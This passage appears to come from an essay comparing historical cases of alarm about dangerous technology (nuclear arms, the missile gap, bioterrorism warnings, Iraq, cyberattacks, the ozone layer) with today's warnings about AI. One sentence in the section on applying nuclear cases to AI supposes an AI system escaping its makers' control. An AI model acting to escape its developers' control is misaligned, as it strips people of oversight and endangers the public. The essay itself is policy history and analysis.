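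This account is the best historical support for the critics of AI alarm, because it describes how a warning about a danger to humanity could create fear that is then used to promote a national cause. It has two weaknesses. First, the scientists may not have frightened people very much. In surveys from before and after the Bikini tests, published by Leonard Cottrell and Sylvia Eberhart, most Americans reported little worry about the bomb. Large majorities had also told pollsters in the autumn of 1945, before the scientists' campaign was properly under way, that the United States should keep the secret to itself. Second, the Cold War had many other causes. In his February 1946 telegram from Moscow, which did much to harden official opinion, George Kennan based his argument on Soviet ideology and Russian insecurity. Washington and Moscow were also already quarrelling over Poland, Iran and Germany.

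The case that distrust would have defeated international control anyway is even stronger. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima and when the scientists' campaign had barely begun, Stalin set up a special committee under his police chief, Lavrentiy Beria, to build a Soviet bomb as fast as possible. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), based partly on Soviet sources, David Holloway portrays Stalin as believing that the American monopoly had upset the balance of power and as determined to break it. Stalin would have found it hard to accept inspectors in his closed country on any terms, and the Senate would have been reluctant to give up the bomb on Soviet terms. Nathan Sears gives much the same explanation, that each side feared the other more than it feared the weapon.

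Boyer could still be right about American culture. The scientists' imagery may have made it easier to win support for civil defence drills and a larger arsenal after the first Soviet test in 1949. But their campaign would then have helped one side in an arms race that it did not start.

### Russell's threat of war

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell shared the scientists' alarm and their hope for a world authority, but he thought the Soviet Union would not join willingly and that a far worse war would follow once it had its own bombs. He concluded that the West should use its nuclear monopoly while it lasted. He made versions of this argument in newspapers, magazines and the House of Lords between 1945 and 1948. In an October 1945 article, he wrote that if the Soviet Union refused to join an international confederation after time to consider, a pretext for war would not be hard to find.

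In a 1948 speech, Bertrand Russell argued that if Soviet aggression continued, it would be morally worse to go to war after the Soviet Union had the bomb than before. According to Global Governance Forum's *Bertrand Russell*, he reasoned that the West would win sooner and with fewer deaths if only one side had atomic weapons. Some who heard of the speech thought he was recommending a first strike.

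Scholars have argued for decades about what Russell was recommending. Perkins, in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, finds the record reasonably clear and concludes that Russell publicly supported a form of preventive war. David Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War against the USSR?*, replies that Russell proposed a conditional threat of war, meant to make war unnecessary. Russell made the dispute worse by denying for a time that he had ever held such a view, then telling a BBC interviewer in 1959 that he had held it and did not repent. Blitz thinks Russell's early restatements of his position were accurate and his later ones mistaken, which made him seem to be hiding something when he wasn't.

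The two readings differ less than their labels suggest. In both, Russell wanted the West to threaten war unless the Soviet Union accepted international control, and such a threat works only if those making it are prepared to carry it out. He hoped Stalin would give way. But by Russell's argument, the West would have had no reason to back down if Stalin refused, because every year of delay brought the Soviet bomb closer.

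No government adopted the idea. Truman's advisers considered preventive war but rejected it on moral and practical grounds in NSC 68, the April 1950 policy paper that called for a huge American military build-up. The United States had only about 50 atomic bombs in 1948, and the Soviet army could have overrun Western Europe in response to an attack. Some American officers did favour striking first, but for national reasons rather than in the hope of creating a world government.

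Russell's case still matters for the argument about AI because he was no nationalist. His concern for the survival of civilisation led him to threaten war, and some modern proposals to attack AI projects follow similar reasoning. But his later life counts against any simple lesson. Once both sides had hydrogen bombs and neither could win a war, the same fear led him to write the Russell–Einstein Manifesto of 1955, which urged governments to renounce war, and then to campaign for Britain to disarm.

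### The missile gap

In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union would soon have far more intercontinental missiles than the United States. Hardly anyone involved claimed to be defending humanity, so the case helps show whether states race when the only alarm is about a rival, a question that theory left open.

The belief drew on real events. In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced the first successful test of an intercontinental missile, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. In November American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by the end of 1962, or a year earlier if it rushed. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1959 that his country had organised mass production of the missiles.

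The Air Force had used the same number a few years before, when it predicted that the Soviet Union would soon have about 500 long-range bombers, partly because American planners had worked out that it would need about that many to destroy its likely targets. CIA analysts then studied the numbers painted on the bombers' tails and found that the factory was building them in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force had assumed, and the bomber forecast collapsed. In a chapter reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, Fred Kaplan writes that Air Force intelligence essentially replaced the word "bombers" with "ICBMs" and kept the 500. Its analysts still held their belief about what the Soviet Union wanted, even though they had lost the evidence for it.

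Later estimates were lower but still far too high. The table compares the main forecast of February 1960 and the Air Force's dissent with the actual number of Soviet launchers. The actual figures come from a later essay by two CIA analysts, which Bird and Bird also reprint.

| Date | Actual launchers | Agreed forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
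| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The agencies' estimates of Soviet missile strength tended to follow their budget interests. The Air Force, which wanted bombers and missiles of its own, gave the highest estimates. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave low ones. Senator Stuart Symington, who was preparing to run for president, took up the claim that the CIA was undercounting Soviet missile tests. He had heard it from a former aide who by then worked for Convair, which made America's Atlas missile. John F. Kennedy used the missile gap in his 1960 campaign.

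New intelligence corrected the overestimate of Soviet missiles. The first successful spy satellite, in August 1960, brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all the earlier U-2 flights combined. In the spring of 1961, a Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovskiy, told his British and American handlers that Khrushchev was bluffing. *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961), which the US State Department has since published, put the Soviet force at only 10 to 25 launchers, down from earlier estimates. It also forecast 75 to 125 for mid-1963, a range that included the true figure. The Air Force still believed there were about 50 launchers, partly because it took aggressive Soviet foreign policy as a sign of a substantial missile force. This reasoning was circular, because the size of the missile force was supposed to show how dangerous Soviet hostility was.

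By 1961, and probably as early as 1959, the gap in fact favoured the United States. In the meantime the government had started or sped up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. Bird and Bird attribute the expansion to the reaction to Sputnik and the Soviet missile test, which also brought new money for science and students. Kennedy accelerated the Minuteman and Polaris missile programmes soon after taking office, and the United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 41 ballistic missile submarines. Robert McNamara (1967), who had been Kennedy's defence secretary, said in his *Mutual Deterrence* speech that the country would not have needed to build so large an arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans. He also defended the decision to build it as reasonable given what he knew in 1961.

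The false forecast probably affected the speed and size of the missile build-up more than the decision to have one. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'*, a talking paper of 1968, holds that the estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it. The agency had an obvious interest in saying so, but the timing partly supports the claim. The United States was developing long-range missiles before Sputnik, and it kept building them after September 1961, when officials knew that they were ahead. Military services, contractors and members of Congress wanted the missiles regardless of the forecast.

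The Soviet response is equally hard to attribute. A later estimate in the same US State Department collection put the Soviet force at 205 to 235 launchers by mid-1964, and the force grew much larger after that. But American intelligence believed that urgent work on the second generation of Soviet missiles had begun in about 1958, before most of the American missiles existed. The Soviet build-up therefore had causes other than the American build-up, which rested on a mistake, although the American lead may have given Soviet leaders another reason to hurry.

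### The war scare of 1983

In March 1983 Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire". That autumn, new American missiles able to hit Soviet territory within minutes were due to arrive in Western Europe. The Soviet intelligence service, the KGB, was developing Project RYaN, an effort to detect preparations for a surprise nuclear attack. From 7 to 11 November NATO held an exercise called Able Archer 83, in which its headquarters practised the move from conventional war to nuclear strikes. According to a widely told story, Soviet leaders thought the exercise might be cover for a real attack and came close to striking first.

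If that is true, it is the most serious case of hostile rhetoric bringing two states close to nuclear war. Miles argues in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) that it is false. He traces most of the evidence to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain and told versions of the story in four books. He finds from archives in former Warsaw Pact countries that Project RYaN was still in early development in 1983 and far from able to give a warning. Soviet memoirs hardly mention the exercise. Vladimir Kryuchkov, who ran the KGB's foreign intelligence, thought the most dangerous moment of the decade was the shooting down of a Korean airliner two months earlier.

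American officials disagreed as well. An intelligence estimate of May 1984 concluded that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent war. In 1990 the president's advisory board on intelligence criticised that view and wrote that the United States "may have inadvertently placed" relations "on a hair trigger". Nate Jones, who edited a collection of documents on the exercise, sides with the board, while Gordon Barrass, Mark Kramer and Vojtech Mastny are among the historians who doubt the story. A letter to the journal *Survival*, reproduced in Unredacted's *Able Archer 83 Less Frightening Than Many Have Claimed* (2017), uses a declassified Air Force report to show that Barrass had the dates of the exercise wrong.

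The doubters have the stronger case for now. Miles points out that the historians who have made most use of Eastern archives reject the near miss most firmly, whereas documents from Western agencies mostly show what Westerners thought the Soviets believed. He admits that the KGB's own archives remain closed to most scholars, so he can't rule out that someone in Moscow panicked. But the story depends so heavily on one defector that it is weak evidence for claims about how alarm affects governments.

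Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, was certainly worried about nuclear war. In June 1983 he told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that war might start through miscalculation, and called this danger the two countries' "common foe". Miles believes that leaders on both sides understood a nuclear war would be a disaster, and that this shared understanding was crucial in preventing one. If he is right, fear for everyone's survival was restraining both governments during the weeks when they are supposed to have nearly lost control.

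### Nuclear winter, *The Day After* and the INF Treaty

The Western public was hearing similar warnings. At the end of October 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan and his colleagues announced their research on nuclear winter, the global cooling that a nuclear war could cause. On 20 November about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas. On 8 December 1987 Reagan and the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. It abolished all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and the two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 of them under mutual inspection.

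There is some direct evidence that the alarm reached the men who signed. Reagan saw the film early, and on 10 October he wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed". On 18 November he wrote that the Soviets were so afraid of attack that someone ought to tell them nobody in Washington intended one. In his memoirs he recalled beginning to realise that autumn how many Soviet officials feared an American first strike. In January 1984 he gave a noticeably warmer speech about the Soviet Union. Beth Fischer argues in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997) that the war scare helped to change his policy. Her argument could hold even if Miles is right that the Soviets were calm, because Reagan could have become more careful if he believed he had frightened them.

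Gorbachev said in a 2000 interview that American and Russian research on nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to act. He was speaking long afterwards and had reasons to present himself as someone who listened to scientists. But Soviet researchers had also run climate models, so his government had heard the warning from its own scientists as well as from Americans it distrusted.

The order of events fits this explanation less well. Reagan had proposed abolishing this class of missile in November 1981, two years before the film, and he called for the eventual elimination of nuclear weapons even in his "evil empire" speech. The Soviet Union first responded to the new American missiles by walking out of the talks, three days after the broadcast. Serious progress came only after Gorbachev took power in 1985 with a weak economy and a wish to spend less on arms. Some credit the missiles, since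 they gave the Soviet Union something to bargain for. An essay on the website E-International Relations instead credits European peace movements and the change of Soviet leadership. The warnings probably made two leaders who already disliked nuclear weapons more determined, but it is hard to believe the warnings would have produced a treaty under Brezhnev.

In a March 1985 report to Congress, the US Defense Department accepted that nuclear winter was possible and used this warning too, to argue for deterrence and for Reagan's planned missile shield. After seeing *The Day After*, Reagan had concluded that the country must do all it could both to keep a deterrent and to prevent a nuclear war. Learning about a danger to humanity did not determine which policy either of them chose. Later researchers have used survey experiments to test whether it determines which policies ordinary voters choose.

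### How far the nuclear cases apply to AI

The nuclear record shows that alarm can lead to secrecy, emergency spending and an arms race. A warning persuaded the United States to build the bomb in secret, and the Soviet Union responded with a crash programme of its own. But that warning was about Germany from the start. To support their argument, critics of AI alarm need a case in which a warning about the danger to humanity turned into a race against a rival. Boyer's account of 1946 is the closest, but the Soviet programme had already begun by then. Bertrand Russell did move from concern for humanity's survival to calling for threats of war, but he had no power to carry them out.

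Nobody can tell from these cases how often alarm leads to an arms race. Historians remember them because they are dramatic, and warnings that officials filed and forgot leave much less of a trace. Adding other cases would change the balance. Public fear of radioactive fallout, for example, helped to bring about the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. The cases are also not independent. The same two governments appear in most of them, and the missiles that Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to destroy were part of a buildup in Europe that earlier alarms had helped to cause.

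The comparison with AI is weak in several ways. Everyone who heard the warnings of 1946 knew what had happened to Hiroshima, whereas nobody has yet seen an AI catastrophe. Governments also controlled the bomb from the start, and it had no commercial market. AI companies sell their systems to millions of customers, which makes a ban more costly but gives ordinary regulators far more ways to intervene.

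A bomb's owner decides how it is used, and building one first made the United States safer in 1945, at least for a few years. But if an AI system escaped its makers' control, the country that won the race could be the first to suffer. That risk gives rival leaders a selfish reason to hold back that Truman and Stalin did not have, although it will only influence leaders who believe that control could fail.

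Mistakes about a rival's AI may also be harder to correct. Satellites ended the belief in a missile gap because Soviet missiles needed launch pads that cameras could see. Satellites can also photograph a large data centre, but the images do not show what the company inside is training or how well it works. The Air Force held to its estimate even when there were launch pads to count, and an agency with a similar stake in its estimate of a rival's AI would face much less contrary evidence.

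## The record on biological weapons, Iraq, cyberattacks and the ozone layer

Four controversies outside the nuclear record show different effects of alarm. Warnings about biological weapons may have given terrorists the idea of making them. Claims about Iraq's weapons made a preventive war acceptable to most Americans in 2003. American officials predicted a catastrophic cyberattack for 25 years but got much less than emergency powers. Alarm about the ozone layer preceded a treaty that almost every country has since joined.

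### Warnings that advertise a weapon

On 16 November 1997 the US defense secretary, William Cohen, held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television. He said the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the city's population. Cohen wanted Americans to take biological weapons more seriously, but a potential attacker can also learn from a public warning that a weapon exists, that it is easy to make or that his enemies fear it.

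On 15 April 1999, Ayman al-Zawahiri, al-Qaeda's deputy leader, wrote to Muhammad Atef, the head of the group's military committee, that he had read most of a book on chemical and biological weapons. He said al-Qaeda had become aware of these weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them by repeatedly expressing concerns" about how easily people could make them. Alan Cullison, a reporter for the *Wall Street Journal*, found the message on one of two computers he bought in Kabul after the American invasion. René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna quote it in CTC Sentinel's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida’s Anthrax Program*, and suggest that Zawahiri may have been thinking of Cohen's broadcast. Al-Qaeda started work on the weapons in May 1999, with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000 and the code name "Yogurt".

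Zawahiri's message is a rare case of someone writing down, at the time, that an enemy's warnings gave him an idea. It is good evidence that public worry drew him towards biological weapons in particular, but it doesn't show that al-Qaeda would otherwise have been content with conventional explosives. The group's leaders already wanted weapons of mass destruction, and Osama bin Laden had called acquiring them a religious duty in 1998. George Tenet, then head of the CIA, thought the group became interested after the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The Jamestown Foundation's *Al-Qaeda’s WMD Strategy Prior to the U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan* offers further possible reasons, including frustration with a nuclear programme that was making no progress.

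Milton Leitenberg, an expert on biological weapons, argued in *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat* (US Army War College, 2005) that American officials had exaggerated the danger of bioterrorism by concentrating on the country's vulnerability and paying too little attention to what terrorists could do. He thought the exaggeration had probably done more than anything else to interest terrorists in biological weapons.

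The same exaggeration may also have misled some terrorists into wasting their time. Zawahiri had read that the weapons were simple to make, but his first recruit, a Pakistani microbiologist, could not obtain a strain of anthrax that causes disease. The next man in charge, Yazid Sufaat, had only a bachelor's degree, and he had to abandon his laboratory in Kandahar when the United States attacked Afghanistan. Aum Shinrikyo had far more money and equipment, yet when it sprayed anthrax from the top of a Tokyo building in 1993, it used a harmless vaccine strain. Accurate technical advice would have helped these groups much more than Cohen's warning did.

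The danger was real. A US presidential commission found in 2005 that al-Qaeda's biological programme had been further ahead than intelligence agencies first thought. A report from Harvard's Belfer Center says Zawahiri cancelled an attack on the New York subway in favour of "something better", which suggests that the group passed up crude poisons because it hoped for worse weapons.

Historians tell a similar story about Shiro Ishii, the army doctor who ran Japan's biological warfare programme. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. Ishii supposedly reasoned that governments would not have banned germ weapons unless they worked, and he used the ban to persuade his superiors. The evidence is weaker than for al-Qaeda, because Ishii's unit burned most of its records in August 1945 and historians have had to rely largely on postwar testimony. Even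 if he did make the argument, he may have been trying to sell a project he already wanted. He built his main research centre only after Japan seized Manchuria in 1931, which gave him secrecy and prisoners to experiment on. Unlike a television warning, a treaty that bans a weapon also gives other governments a reason not to use it.

The usual reply to Leitenberg is that silence would have left the United States without defences. In 1999, after several years of such warnings, the government set up a national stockpile of medicines and a network of laboratories that could identify biological agents. Both helped in October 2001, when someone posted anthrax to American journalists and members of Congress. A state laboratory in the network helped to identify the first case, and thousands of people who might have been exposed took antibiotics. Five people died, but more would probably have died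 without these preparations.

The defences also created a danger. The FBI eventually concluded that Bruce Ivins, a government scientist with access to secure laboratories, was solely responsible for the anthrax letters, as CTC Sentinel recounts. A 2011 scientific review found the laboratory evidence consistent with this but not conclusive. If the FBI was right, the attacker got his skills and anthrax from the programme meant to protect the country. After the letters, the government spent billions of dollars a year on biodefence, and many more people gained access to dangerous germs.

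A government can prepare for an attack without explaining in public how easily one could succeed, although it may struggle to get money for defences against something it won't describe. With AI, the risky part of a warning is probably the claim that the technology would make its owner supreme, because that would attract governments. But governments learn nothing from that claim if they already believe it. In September 2017, almost six years before the extinction statement, Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren that whoever led in AI would rule the world.

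### Iraq and threat inflation

The anthrax letters contained the phrases "Death to America" and "Allah is great". According to a CTC Sentinel (2026) article, the letters strongly influenced President George W. Bush and his war cabinet, because terrorists now seemed to be using weapons of mass destruction inside the United States. In the summer of 2002, his administration began a public campaign for war against Iraq.

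*Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas* (Kaufmann, 2004) identifies four claims that officials made in the campaign for the invasion of Iraq: that Saddam Hussein would try to kill Americans whatever the risk to himself, that he was working with al-Qaeda, that he was close to getting nuclear weapons, and that he already had chemical and biological ones. Almost none of this proved correct.

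Kaufmann does not call a claim threat inflation just because it turned out to be wrong. He looks for any of four signs:

- The claim goes beyond what disinterested experts would consider plausible.
- The speaker assumes the worst on a whole series of questions that have little to do with each other.
- The speaker demands less proof for alarming evidence than for reassuring evidence.
- The reasoning is circular.

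He finds all four in the case for war. For example, officials treated Saddam's hostility as evidence that he had the weapons, and the weapons as evidence of his hostility.

The best-known evidence cited for an Iraqi nuclear weapons programme was Iraq's attempt to buy aluminium tubes, which officials said were suitable only for enriching uranium. Analysts in three government departments and agencies had already concluded that the evidence did not support this claim. Iraq had ordered 120,000 tubes, far too many for enrichment but a plausible number for artillery, and their coating suited rockets. Before the vote in Congress, the administration released part of an intelligence estimate on Iraq but kept secret 40 caveats and dissents, including a State Department objection to the claim about the tubes.

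Kaufmann's most disputed conclusion is that officials chose the intelligence that suited them and that the agencies had not simply made mistakes. The 2005 presidential commission found that the agencies had been wrong in almost all their prewar judgments about Iraq's weapons, and found no evidence that political pressure had changed those judgments. The two accounts are partly compatible, since officials can exaggerate an estimate that is already too high. But the agencies' errors mean that some of those who raised the alarm probably believed it.

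#### How the question changed

Before 2002, Americans mainly debated how to stop Iraq from attacking its neighbours, and most experts thought the United States could contain it. Condoleezza Rice, later Bush's national security adviser, wrote in 2000 that Iraqi weapons would be "unusable because any attempt to use them will bring national obliteration". People who wanted to overthrow Saddam were losing this argument, so, in Kaufmann's account, they asked instead whether he might attack Americans at home, perhaps through terrorists.

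Kaufmann takes the idea from the political scientist William Riker, who studied how politicians on the losing side of one issue can win by making another issue more important. Voters do not have to change their minds about the first issue. Someone could believe that Iraq posed little danger to Kuwait and still support a war to protect New York. It helps if the new issue is unfamiliar, because few people have settled opinions on it. Saddam's intentions towards the American mainland were unfamiliar, and they were hard to discuss without seeming to defend him.

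Independent experts helped to persuade people who distrusted Bush. Kenneth Pollack, a former CIA analyst who had supported containment in 1999, published a book in 2002 that described Saddam as reckless and even "inadvertently suicidal". At least ten members of Congress cited him when explaining their support for war. Congress enabled the war in October 2002, when 77 senators and 296 representatives voted to authorise force. Many of them gave the nuclear threat as a main reason.

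#### How much did the campaign change?

Kaufmann's polling figures give his argument mixed support. In November 2001, 74% of Americans favoured invading Iraq. Support fell to about 50% by August 2002, then rose during the campaign for war to 66% in March 2003. The campaign therefore regained part of the support that existed just after the attacks of 11 September. The share willing to invade without the United Nations or allies rose from 20% in June 2002 to 45% in August and 55% the following March. Most of that increase came before Vice President Dick Cheney's speech of 26 August, one of the first major speeches of the campaign.

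In *Selling the Market Short* (Krebs and Kaufmann 2005), an exchange of letters, Ronald Krebs argues that 11 September explains the failure of opposition to the Iraq War better than presidential power does. He says the attacks led Americans to think about what was possible instead of what was probable, so Democrats who thought Saddam probably had no nuclear weapons kept quiet. In *Was effective opposition to the Iraq War impossible* (2005), Daniel Nexon finds Krebs broadly persuasive but warns that the reasoning could become circular. The opposition's failure does not prove that it was bound to fail, since Democrats might have found better arguments or organised better.

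Jane Kellett Cramer, in *Militarized Patriotism* (2007), rejects both explanations. She argues that pressure to be patriotic silenced the opposition, and that this pressure came from a habit of deferring to the president that Americans had developed during the Cold War. Thrall, who co-edited a book on threat inflation, says scholars have four competing explanations for why it worked in this case, and no neat consensus.

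The polls are evidence that the 11 September attacks alone don't explain public support for invading Iraq, because support fell for nine months after them and rose again once officials began campaigning for war. But the campaign might well have failed without the attacks. In 1998 some of the same people had signed a public letter calling for Saddam's removal, and they obtained only $97 million from Congress, for an Iraqi exile group. Few Americans told pollsters that they would go to war to spread democracy or secure oil, so claims about Iraq's weapons were probably necessary as well.

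Iraq is therefore good evidence that fear of a rival's technology can help leaders win approval for extraordinary measures, but poor evidence that it makes leaders want them. Kaufmann writes that top officials had wanted to overthrow Saddam since early 2001, and an intelligence official who supported the war said that they "needed something that inspired fear". Similarly, a government that already wanted to act against a rival's AI programme might find warnings useful, even if the people who gave them had asked for something else.

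Robin (2013), in *Bush Did Not Simply Lie in the Run-up to the Iraq War*, argues that blaming exaggeration alone oversimplifies what happened. He thinks Bush's case for war belonged to a long tradition of national security argument on both left and right. Bush said, for instance, that the world might not be certain Saddam had a nuclear weapon until he used it. People who want to regulate a new technology before it causes a disaster reason in much the same way. A small or uncertain danger can justify a safety inspection more easily than an invasion, so people who argue from uncertainty need to consider how much harm their proposed response would do if they were wrong.

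### Predictions of a "cyber Pearl Harbor"

Before the war, Iraq had also appeared on lists of states that might attack American computers. Sean Lawson, who studies how people talk about cyber security, mentions this in *Beyond Cyber-Doom* as one of many changes in the supposed enemy. American experts worried mainly about foreign spies in the 1980s, then about terrorists, then hostile states, then terrorists again after 11 September, and states again before the invasion of Iraq. The disaster they described changed less. It was usually an attack over the internet that would knock out electricity, transport and banking together.

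Americans have compared such an attack to Pearl Harbor since 1991. Leon Panetta said at his confirmation hearing as defense secretary that the next Pearl Harbor could be a cyberattack that crippled the electrical grid, according to *Is Cyberattack the Next Pearl Harbor* (2016). In October 2012 he warned of a "cyber-Pearl Harbor" in a speech that made the front page of the *New York Times*, as Physics Today's *Cyberattack threat at Pearl Harbor scale* (2012) reported. *Cyber Pearl Harbor*, by Lawson and Michael Middleton, examined 25 years of the phrase's use and found that government officials were mainly responsible for spreading it. The officials often lacked evidence and were vague about who would attack, but journalists repeated their claims uncritically.

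The Copenhagen School mentioned warnings about cyberattacks in 1998 but thought them unimportant. Hansen and Nissenbaum (2009), in *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School*, argue that governments had since securitised cyber security in a distinctive way. They use the word "hypersecuritisation" for scenarios in which one attack sets off many disasters almost at once. Because nothing on that scale has happened before, sceptics can easily accuse people who give such warnings of exaggerating, but the imagined damage is so great that ignoring the warnings also seems reckless. Warnings of human extinction from AI are open to the same accusation and are hard to ignore for the same reason.

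According to Hansen and Nissenbaum, the scenarios are more convincing because people who have dealt with a computer virus or a stolen card number can more easily imagine a national disaster. People also tend to defer to computer scientists, because few outsiders can check their claims. This deference makes a political choice look like a technical one. For example, a minister can avoid a debate about how much surveillance citizens want by saying that engineers have determined how much a network needs.

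#### Did the language produce extraordinary measures?

Hansen and Nissenbaum cite new institutions as proof of securitisation, including a commission that President Clinton set up in 1996 and a cyber defence centre that opened in Estonia in 2008 with NATO's backing. These institutions show that governments took the subject seriously, but they are weak evidence of extraordinary measures, since governments also set up commissions and research centres for problems that nobody regards as a threat to survival.

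Estonia is a good test because its government had suffered a real attack. In April 2007, after it decided to move a Soviet war memorial out of central Tallinn, hackers disabled the websites of the president, parliament, newspapers and the two largest banks. Estonia's defence minister called it a national security situation, and newspapers abroad called it the first war in cyberspace. NATO sent experts and later supported the cyber defence centre in Tallinn, but its members did not treat the attack as obliging them to defend Estonia. The Estonians couldn't prove that the Russian government was responsible, and the hackers had not damaged power stations or killed anyone. Hansen and Nissenbaum call the result a partial success for the people who wanted to securitise the issue.

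American officials also got mixed results. Lawson credits the doom scenarios with helping to bring about a White House cyber security coordinator and a military Cyber Command. But in 2008 foreign spies had used an infected USB drive to get into the Pentagon's classified networks, a breach that William Lynn, as deputy defense secretary, later called a turning point in the country's cyber defence. Officials therefore already had a serious intrusion to persuade them, without the scenarios. Lawson also mentions Stuxnet, the software that sabotaged Iran's nuclear facilities and that reports attributed to the United States and Israel. Secret sabotage in another country is an extraordinary measure, but the purpose of Stuxnet was to slow Iran's nuclear programme, not to prevent a cyber Pearl Harbor.

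Defense Secretary Panetta compared the danger of a cyberattack to Pearl Harbor, but he could not get even ordinary regulation through Congress. In August 2012 the Senate blocked a bill to set security standards for critical infrastructure, which business groups opposed as a burden. It blocked the bill again in November, a month after his speech. President Obama then ordered officials to work with industry on a framework of security standards that companies could adopt voluntarily.

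#### Fatigue and neglect

Fatigue with the warnings may explain this weak response, but business lobbying explains the Senate's votes at least as well. Lawson's *Cybersecurity Discourse in the United States* has a chapter called "When Fear Fails", and *Why “Cyber Pearl Harbor” Won’t Be Like Pearl Harbor At All* (Husick and Turzanski, 2012) called Panetta's speech both late and unrealistic. But officials kept using the Pearl Harbor comparison for a quarter of a century, which suggests they thought people were still listening.

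Others accuse the officials of drawing attention to the wrong danger. Before the 2016 presidential election, Russian hackers stole emails from Democrats, which others published. The hackers used simple methods, including a fake security notice that persuaded the chairman of Hillary Clinton's campaign to give away his password. Lawson and Middleton report that many people afterwards blamed the fixation on Pearl Harbor for distracting the country from this kind of attack. In *Is Pearl Harbor still a valid cyber metaphor*, an article for a defence news site, Lawson and Middleton (2019) predicted that the next big attack would probably begin with an innocent-looking email.

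Their criticism is plausible but hard to test. To show that the language caused the neglect, someone would have to find officials who neglected common attacks because they were preparing for a catastrophe. Many organisations neglect password security for other reasons, such as cost and inconvenience. The distinction between catastrophic and common attacks can also be misleading. Hackers who cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015 first got into the electricity companies' networks with deceptive emails. In May 2021 criminals used a stolen password to enter the network of Colonial Pipeline, which then shut down the largest fuel pipeline in the United States for several days. Better protection against ordinary attacks would have helped to prevent both.

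According to Gomez and Villar (2018), in *Fear, Uncertainty, and Dread*, states had gained little from cyberattacks by 2018, so the predictions of disaster had not yet come true. They could still come true, particularly as AI makes attacks easier. But over the period Lawson and Middleton studied, decades of alarm produced more military organisation and some modest regulation, and there is little sign that it produced emergency rule.

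### The ozone layer

Hansen and Nissenbaum point out that environmental campaigners have an advantage over people who warn about cyberattacks, because they can show pictures of the damage. Scientists who studied the ozone layer lacked this advantage at first. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a theory that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and harms crops. Nobody had yet measured an ozone loss that could be traced to CFCs.

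The theory alarmed many Americans, who bought fewer spray cans. The United States banned most uses of CFCs in aerosols in 1978, and Canada, Norway and Sweden took similar steps. Most of Europe did much less. In March 1985, governments signed a convention in Vienna that committed them to research and cooperation but did not require them to cut CFCs.

Two months later, Joseph Farman and his colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that the springtime ozone layer above their Antarctic station had thinned by roughly 40% since the 1970s. Satellite pictures of the thinning became famous, and it became known as the ozone hole. On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, agreeing to freeze their use of CFCs and then halve it by the end of the century.

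The hole was discovered before the agreement, but Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, writes in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the negotiators largely set it aside because scientists had not yet established what caused it. Research flights over Antarctica in August and September 1987 produced strong evidence against CFCs, but the scientists announced their first results two weeks after the signing. The governments therefore acted on a theory, on measurements of rising chlorine and on forecasts of future damage. The hole probably still made it harder for politicians to ignore the subject.

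The agreement also cost the United States little compared with its benefits. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits worth more than $3 trillion, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer over many decades. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein emphasises these figures in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007). By the same estimates, the United States would have gained from cutting its own emissions even if no other country had followed, so it didn't need to trust its rivals before acting.

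A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, so there were few producers to persuade. The American company DuPont alone made about a quarter. DuPont had opposed controls for years, but in 1986 it endorsed an international limit. It expected regulation in the United States and preferred rules that would also bind its foreign competitors. Chemists knew of possible substitutes for some uses, although many were not ready for sale in 1987. The treaty encouraged companies to finish developing them, since they could now be sure of a market. Edward Parson, in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), gives much of the credit for later and deeper cuts to panels of industry experts who worked out which uses could be replaced and how quickly.

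Rivalry persisted. Some Europeans suspected that the Americans wanted controls because DuPont was secretly ahead in developing substitutes. The Soviet Union obtained an exception for factories it was already building. Negotiators dealt with such problems by bargaining. They also barred members from trading CFCs with countries that stayed out, which limited the profit from refusing to join. Poorer countries received extra time to comply in 1987 and money from a special fund in 1990.

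Nathan Sears counted the ozone layer as a success, but the great powers took no extraordinary measures to protect it. Governments set production limits, checked reported figures, and revised the limits at regular meetings, much as they do with other pollutants. Alarm put the danger on the agenda, and ordinary regulation was enough to deal with it. This supports the case for a risk-based framing, but it does not prove that calmer language would have worked, because campaigners had used frightening language from the start.

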